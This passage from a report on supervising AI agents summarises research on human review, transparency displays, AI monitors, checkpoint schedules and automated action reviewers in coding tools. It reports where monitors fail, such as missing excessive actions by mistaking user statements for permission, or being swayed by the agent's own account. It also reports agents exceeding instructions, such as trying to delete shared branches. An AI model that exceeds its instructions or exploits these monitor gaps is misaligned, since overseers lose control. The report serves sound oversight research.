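People can also check carefully in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed an automatic test, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it broke a requirement but passed the test (a silent defect). Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions.

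They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they did not fix the defect as when they did.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required test. But in 23 tasks the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 tasks they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 tasks and fixed it in 26. Two more participants fixed a defect without a targeted test.

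One task shows the difference between generic and revealing evidence. The code was supposed to calculate a customer's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example or a test with a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero but the code would return the full charge.

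These numbers are encouraging for checks on an agent's understanding. People recognised evidence of the defect 86% of the time once it was on the screen. They failed more often because they never produced such evidence. A prediction check that shows the accounts manager "412 forecast, 4,120 found" produces that evidence, while asking the agent whether everything is correct does not.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Across the whole experiment, people were no better at fixing silent defects after seeing a visible failure than before.

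Results improved from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second. Between the halves, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and some said this made them check more thoroughly, but practice could also explain the improvement. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

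### Missing steps and wrong contents

A diagram of the agent's work did much better in another experiment than the flowchart did in the Magentic-UI study. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a finished run into a graph. Users can open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs on office tasks, sometimes with the graph and sometimes with only the chat, a list of completed steps and the final output. They correctly judged the run in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%).

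The benefit depended on the type of error.

| Error in the run | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and irrelevant articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The agent never wrote non-fiction books to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the existing reviews but did not use them to exclude duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

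The graph helped most when a step was missing or led to the wrong place. One participant saw two branches writing to two sheets and realised that there should be a third. It helped least when the steps were right but the agent had misjudged something within a step. This may explain why the flowchart did badly in the Magentic-UI study, where the errors included estimated prices and unstated assumptions. In the invoice case, a graph could show that no step excludes audited invoices, but it would not reveal the wrong dates, because the step containing them would look normal.

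Two of the four errors came from the prompt, which did not match the task participants knew they were meant to complete. The agent had followed the prompt, so checking its work against the prompt alone would not have revealed these errors. Supervisors have the same problem when they write an instruction that does not match what they meant.

How people used the information also mattered. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One participant saw three CVs in a folder and three rows in the results, and assumed that the task had worked. Those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the prompt, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. People who compared sources without the graph were right in 6 of 10 sessions, while people who had the graph but made no comparison were right in 4 of 10. More careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so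 these figures do not prove that comparing would help everyone equally.

Every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have scored 100%. The results don't show whether the graph would also lead people to reject good work.

### Showing operators reasons and predictions

Older experiments with unmanned vehicles did include both good and bad advice. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked participants to choose between two plans for each mission. An agent recommended one of the plans and was wrong in three out of eight missions. Each participant used three displays, matching the levels of the 2014 transparency model. One showed only the basic plan, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third also showed the agent's projections and their uncertainty.

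*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a review of this line of research, reports that participants performed better as the display included more levels. They were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones with the fullest display, and they did not take longer or report a heavier workload. Their trust in the agent also rose, even though the agent was often wrong. The review suggests that operators can come to trust an agent's assessment of its own limits when it reveals how uncertain it is.

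The agent made mistakes in this experiment because it didn't account for outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent. Operators who had that information could find the omission by checking the agent's reasons against it. An accounts manager could catch a mistake about the fiscal quarter in the same way, but might miss one about customers' links, because the manager may not know how the archive behaves either. The operators also had only two plans to compare, on a display that researchers had designed for that task, which is much easier than checking a trace with dozens of steps.

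Later studies support the main result but differ on some details. In a replication that the review describes, operators again performed best with the fullest display, but they took longer to respond. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested an adviser that was right 75% of the time. People used its advice more accurately when they saw how it had reached its recommendation and what outcome it predicted. Telling them whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident gave no overall benefit. When it reported lower confidence, people rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice. Like a success forecast, a statement of confidence does not show the supervisor what might be wrong.

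In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. The extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although they had expected it to help most when people had to decide without one. One possible reason is that a recommendation gives people a specific claim to check against the information.

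More detail can also do harm. In one experiment covered by the review, participants guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader suggested changes of route. Giving a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", made participants less likely to accept bad suggestions without thinking. When the agent added the age of the report, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour", participants were about as complacent as those given no reason, and they trusted the agent more than those given only the reason. The researchers suggest that the extra detail was ambiguous, since it is hard to know what an hour-old report of fog implies about the road now. A technical report from DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, warns that too much information may overwhelm operators, and notes that results for trust and usability vary between studies.

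### Naming the mismatch

An interface can also state directly how the agent's understanding differs from what the person seems to expect. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), 30 participants taught a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards. One version of the agent estimated what the teacher thought it knew and pointed out when this differed from what it actually knew. For example, it might tell the teacher that they seemed to be teaching a rule about shape, but that it had not yet ruled out a rule about how the shapes were filled.

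After this feedback, participants chose more informative cards than after two ordinary statements about the agent's knowledge, and they rated the feedback as more useful. Their confidence did not rise significantly, whereas the new Magentic-UI design raised confidence without helping people catch more errors. However, the task was very simple, and the agent could identify its own uncertainty. An agent that treated "last quarter" as certainly meaning July to September would report no gap, even if that reading were wrong.

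In the invoice case, the harness can supply the comparison from a source other than the agent's own reading. The table shows four ways to present the same wrong selection to the accounts manager.

| What the manager sees | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "Selected last quarter's paid invoices, archived them and emailed the totals" | The process looks reasonable under either reading |
| A green check mark beside "Invoices are from last quarter" | The agent's reading looks like a verified fact |
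| "Assumption: last quarter means July to September" | The manager can reject the claim, if they read it |
| "Selected: July to September. Firm's fiscal calendar: August to October" | The mismatch is visible without any further search |

The comparison in the last row is the most useful, but someone has to know that the fiscal calendar is relevant. An assumption list needs less preparation, but the manager has to notice more.

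### Replies that readers cannot interpret

Even a truthful answer fails as a check if the supervisor can't tell what it means. Suppose the agent wrongly uses the calendar quarter and tells the accounts manager that it "archived set Q-cal as per N2". In the agent's notes, "Q-cal" means the calendar quarter and "N2" is a note about which dates to use. An accounts manager who doesn't know these labels can't spot the mistake.

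Private references like these were common in the 258 replies that Jiang and colleagues judged unusable. Of these, 46% pointed to material the requester had never seen and 42% used a label the agent had made up. In one, Claude Opus 5 cited two papers as "R07" and "R09", the identifiers its search tool had returned with them. A reply could have several faults, and 28% of the unusable replies did not answer the request. The share of unusable replies ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5.

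About 53% of these labels appeared in the agent's own files, its tool commands or its saved notes from earlier sessions before they appeared in a reply. A supervisor who returns to a long project is therefore likely to see names that the agent chose days earlier. Five testers spent a median of 85 seconds on the replies that most of them found unusable and 50 seconds on the rest.

A second model can rewrite such a reply more clearly. When Jiang and colleagues gave a model the request, the original reply and the full record of the work, the share of unusable replies fell from 52% to 36%. In a blind test, human readers rejected 52% of the original replies and 32% of the rewrites. Errors and omissions also fell, from 1.41 to 1.13 per reply, so the rewrites did not become clearer by leaving out results. But a rewriter that relies on the agent's account may repeat the agent's misunderstanding in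 fluent prose. In the invoice case, the supervisor should ask the rewriter to keep the dates, file names and counts.

### Having another model watch the agent

Supervisors might use another AI model as a monitor to catch errors they would miss. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated online shop where agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock corrections. Agents typically failed by overlooking a fact, such as a newer refund policy or a memo that changed the promised delivery dates.

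Each monitor followed 87 recorded runs, 62 of which were heading for failure. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the agent continue or replace the action with another. It could intervene only once per run and did not know how the run would end. After an intervention, the researchers restored the simulation to that point, applied the new action and let the original agent continue five times. They also replayed the agent's own action five times from the same point. The effect of the intervention is the difference:

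effect = success rate after the monitor's action − success rate after the agent's own action

This subtracts the runs in which the agent would have recovered anyway. The net score in the table averages the effect over all 87 runs and takes off 5 points for every intervention.

| Monitor | Intervened in failing runs | Effect in failing runs | Intervened in good runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
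| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

The monitors intervened in almost every failing run and in few of the successful ones. Most of the successful runs came from a stronger agent, so the monitors might have recognised that agent's style instead of the quality of its work. The researchers tested this with extra successful runs from the weaker agents and found no sign that the monitors were relying on style.

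However, interventions raised the success rate by less than half even with the best monitor. A monitor can detect a problem without choosing an action that fixes it. GPT-6.1 Sol is the clearest example. When it reviewed a whole run already known to have failed, its suggested correction raised success by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it monitored the same runs live. In live runs, it tended to intervene early and tell the agent to read a document or record, but the agent could read it and still make the same mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference, so a model's ability to explain a failure afterwards does not always overstate its ability to prevent one.

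These results do not show that AI monitors are better than people, because no people took the test. The tasks were also ones where the shop's records were enough to work out the correct action. An AI monitor with access to the audit register could check all 212 invoices against it without getting bored. But if nothing in the firm's records defines "last quarter", the monitor has no better evidence than the agent, and only the accounts manager can settle what the phrase means.

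The test also contained far more failing runs than an office would normally see. At the rates for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a monitor intervenes in every job heading for failure and in 12% of the good ones. If 50 of every 1,000 jobs were heading for failure, it would raise 50 justified warnings and 114 false ones. False alarms did little damage in the simulation because the agents usually completed the task anyway. If each warning went to the accounts manager instead, the manager would have to work out which ones were real, and about 70% would be false.

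## How often to check, and what several checks achieve together

Each check takes some of the supervisor's time and may stop the agent until an answer arrives. But the longer a supervisor waits, the more work may rest on a mistake, and an answer about the goal becomes less useful as the work proceeds. For example, confirming every step may take an accounts manager as long as doing the job by hand, but checking only at the end may mean tracing a wrong total back through dozens of steps.

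### Confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants mostly followed the same cycle. They checked the final result (confirmation). If it was wrong, they inspected the steps from the start until they found the first error (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction) and waited while it repeated the later steps (redo). Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

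The researchers turned this cycle into a formula for the time a job takes. Suppose the supervisor has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time to finish is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t*<sub>confirm</sub> + *P*(*i*, *j*) *V*(*j*) + Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *F*(*k*) [*t*<sub>diagnose</sub> + *t*<sub>correct</sub> + *t*<sub>redo</sub> + *V*(*k* − 1)]

*P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that every step since the last check is right, and *V*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* to the end with the best later checks. The sum covers each step *k* where the first error could be, and *F*(*k*) is the probability that it is there. If the first error is at *k*, the supervisor inspects the steps up to *k* and explains the correction, the agent redoes everything from *k* to *j*, and the job continues from step *k* − 1, the last one known to be right. In the best schedule,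 each *j* minimizes *T*. The time spent explaining corrections does not affect the choice of *j*, because the supervisor has to explain every error no matter when it is found.

### A schedule worked by hand

Suppose the agent prepares an email to finance in three steps. It chooses the dates, selects the paid invoices and drafts the email with the totals. In this invented example, it gets the first step right 70% of the time and each of the others 95% of the time. Confirming takes 2 minutes, inspecting a step takes 1 minute and redoing a step takes 4. The accounts manager checks after step 1 and again at the end. The calculation works backwards:

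1. After step 2, only the final check remains. There is a 5% chance that step 3 is wrong, which costs 1 minute of inspection and 4 of redoing, followed by another check. So *V*(2) = 2 + 0.05 × (5 + *V*(2)), which gives 2.37 minutes.
2. After step 1, the final check has to cover two steps. An error in step 2 costs 1 minute of inspection and 8 of redoing. An error that first appears in step 3 has a probability of 4.75% and costs 2 minutes of inspection and 4 of redoing. So *V*(1) = 2 + 0.05 × (9 + *V*(1)) + 0.0475 × (6 + 2.37), or 3.00 minutes.
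3. At the start, the first check covers only step 1, which is wrong 30% of the time. So *V*(0) = 2 + 0.7 × 3.00 + 0.3 × (5 + *V*(0)), or 8.00 minutes.

The same method gives the time for the other schedules. None of the figures includes the agent's first attempt at each step.

| Checks after | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Steps 1, 2 and 3 | 9.7 minutes |
| Steps 1 and 3 | 8.0 minutes |
| Steps 2 and 3 | 9.5 minutes |
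| Step 3 only | 9.5 minutes |

Checking every step is about as slow as checking only at the end. The extra check is worthwhile only after the unreliable step. If the agent also chose the right dates 95% of the time, a single check at the end would take 3.9 minutes, compared with 5.4 for checks after steps 1 and 3.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated 16-step image-editing task. When each step had a 70% chance of success or less, the best schedule checked after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly once accuracy passed 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the others, the checks clustered there. It was better to space checks further apart when confirmation was slower, or when diagnosing or redoing steps was faster.

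### Testing the schedule on people

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule of checks and once with a single check at the end, and the agent made its mistake at the same point both times. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's schedule, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the model's schedule.

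The extra checks cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because people had to consider only the most recent steps.

Every run in this time comparison contained a mistake. At the accuracy levels the researchers used to set the schedules, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and extra checks only slow those runs down, so the average saving in ordinary use would be smaller. In separate simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best schedule with randomly placed checks. When all steps are equally reliable, the number of checks seems to matter more than their positions.

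The formula also assumes that a supervisor who looks at a wrong result will recognise it. In the study of commercial agents, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 runs, and reviewers in other experiments missed far more. If people read less carefully as the number of checks grows, a schedule may catch fewer errors than the formula predicts.

### What people do with frequent approval requests

Evidence from coding tools suggests that people do read less carefully. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of the tool's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it submits. The approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because most of the commands are safe. Users may also reject a plan that contains no mistake because they prefer a different approach.

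In a more informative experiment from the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even the early rate is low, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

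Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% had switched to a mode that skips them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. Similarly, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users of its coding agent, Codex, allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

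Experienced users let an agent act without individual approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Experienced users seem to let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections.

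The agent also stops on its own to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In the *SWE-chat* logs, which came from a different group of users, interruptions were more common than questions. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to get approval in 11%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

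Supervisors who run several agents have little attention to spare for checks. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Software engineer Lorin Hochstein points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, and that the study does not discuss whether this matters to the business. An idle agent may do much less harm than a mistake in a live ledger.

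### Checking before consequential steps

A supervisor can place checkpoints at fixed intervals, such as every ten steps, or before steps with serious consequences. A fixed interval limits how much work the agent may have to redo, but the agent could archive the invoices at step 13 and not pause until step 20. With a checkpoint before each serious step, the agent would pause just before running the archive command.

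The benefit of a check is roughly the chance of a mistake, times the chance that the check catches it, times the loss it prevents. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 5%, and a check takes 2 minutes and catches 60% of mistakes. The check saves only 0.3 minutes on average if the mistake would waste 10 minutes, which doesn't justify doing it, but it saves 18 minutes on average if the mistake would waste 600.

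Few steps need such a check. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that paused only before irreversible actions would pause about four times in 500 actions, compared with 50 times if it paused every ten. A language model classified the actions, and software work dominates the sample, so the share in an accounts office could be quite different.

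The harness should decide which steps are consequential, because an agent that mistakes the live ledger for a test copy will see no reason to pause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistaking a shared resource for a test one among the main reasons agents take dangerous actions. In another case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches from the shared copy of a project, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

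A late checkpoint does not replace an early one. If the agent chose the wrong quarter at the start, a check before archiving can prevent the harm but not the wasted work. The accounts manager would therefore check the dates once the agent has explored the ledger, the actual list of invoices before the agent archives them, and the email before it goes out.

### How coding tools combine checks

Claude Code now has a similar sequence. The user can review a plan before the work starts, and the agent can ask questions along the way. In auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most paid plans in August 2026, the agent can read files and edit the project without approval. A separate model checks most other actions, including most shell commands, for destructive or irreversible effects and for data leaving the user's environment. If that model blocks three actions in a row or twenty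 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Codex puts its checks at the edge of a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. In one internal example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would previously have interrupted the user. Instead, a separate reviewing agent approved 713 of them and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those 7 cases, which left 3 requests for the user.

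People can add their own rules for when the consequences of an agent's work call for more checking. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding, but goes back to reviewing each item when the agent's work affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

These automated reviewers mainly perform constraint checks. Of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had exceeded its instructions, the reviewing model missed 17%. In those cases, it usually identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. It would be even less likely to notice that an agent had archived invoices from July to September, because the command would look like exactly what the manager had asked for. A sequence of approvals therefore still needs an intent check near the beginning.

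### The risk that remains after a pass

The formula for the remaining risk, introduced with intent checks, also shows what several checks can achieve. In an invented example, an agent misunderstands 10% of its jobs. A check catches 60% of these misunderstandings but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the jobs the agent understood. In the earlier notation, *p* is 0.10, *m* is 0.40 and *c* is 0.95.

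Out of 1,000 jobs, the agent misunderstands 100 and understands 900. The check passes 40 of the misunderstood jobs and 855 of the understood ones, so about 4.5% of the jobs that pass (40/895) are still misunderstood. The effect of a second check of the same quality depends on which misunderstandings it misses.

| Checks passed | Misunderstood jobs | Understood jobs | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
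| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Two, independent | 16 | 812 | 1.9% |
| Two, with half of the first check's misses impossible for the second to catch | 28 | 812 | 3.3% |
| Two that fail in exactly the same cases | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

Two checks are independent here if the second is just as likely to catch a misunderstanding the first missed as one the first caught. If the second check fails in exactly the same cases as the first, it catches nothing new, but it still takes time and may create unjustified confidence.

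Even when checks are independent, each one stops fewer misunderstood jobs than the last but raises nearly as many false alarms. The first stops 60 misunderstood jobs and raises 45 false alarms. The second stops 24 more and raises about 43, and a third would stop about 10 more and raise 41. A supervisor who has to investigate every alarm would soon do better to improve one check than to add another.

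The supervisor can also require both checks to raise an alarm before stopping the work. With the invented numbers and independent checks, this would catch only 36 of the 100 misunderstandings but reduce false alarms to about 2. Claude Code's automated reviewer works this way. A quick filter examines each action, and a slower one re-examines only the actions that the first flags. On 10,000 real actions, the second stage reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. The share of excessive actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

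### Why checks fail together

An agent's answers about its intent, state and predictions are often far from independent, because one wrong belief can produce all of them. Suppose the agent wrongly takes "last quarter" to mean July to September. It says it will archive last quarter's 212 paid invoices, predicts that 212 will move and reports afterwards that it has archived all 212. These answers agree, but they would also agree if the agent had the right dates, so their agreement is no evidence that it understood the task.

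Different checks can share a weakness even when they do not rely on the agent's answers. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on the same dangerous commands. The reviewer blocked 937 and missed 116. Testers rejected only 6 of the 116, compared with the roughly 16 expected if their successes had been independent of the reviewer's. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise. Stopping every command that either the tester or the reviewer rejected would have raised detection from 89.0% with the reviewer alone to 89.6%.

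That comparison concerns dangerous commands, not misunderstandings. An experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju came closer to combining checks by letting some participants both edit the plan and correct individual actions, but success did not differ significantly overall. Neither experiment measured how much risk remains after an agent has passed an intent check, a state check and a prediction check, so the figures in the table above are not a substitute for a measured result.

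Outside evidence makes checks less dependent if it doesn't come from the agent's own reading, as with the firm's fiscal calendar. A count of the archived invoices doesn't qualify, because the agent's filter selected them.

A fresh reader is a person or a second model that reviews the task without having taken part in the work. When Anthropic tested its reviewing model on excessive actions, the model did worse with the agent's messages and tool results included than with only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The developers think the longer record was harder to read and let the agent's own account influence the verdict. A version given only the actions missed even fewer problems, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested. The fresh reader therefore needs the original instruction and the proposed action, but not the agent's reasons for it.

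According to the talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026), a separate evaluator still tends to be generous towards another language model's work, though developers can make it critical more easily than they can make the agent critical of itself. A second model may also interpret "last quarter" the same way as the first. It is a better check if it also receives the firm's calendar, or if the manager asks it to list every plausible interpretation instead of choosing one.

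A question with a specific answer, such as the earlier test case about an October invoice, lets the manager check the agent's answer against their own knowledge. Asking the agent whether it is sure about the quarter only prompts it to consult the same belief again.

Several checks can also fail together because they rely on the same supervisor. A manager who has forgotten the audit rule may approve the plan, the list of limits and the final preview. A comparison with the audit register then adds more than another approval would, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.
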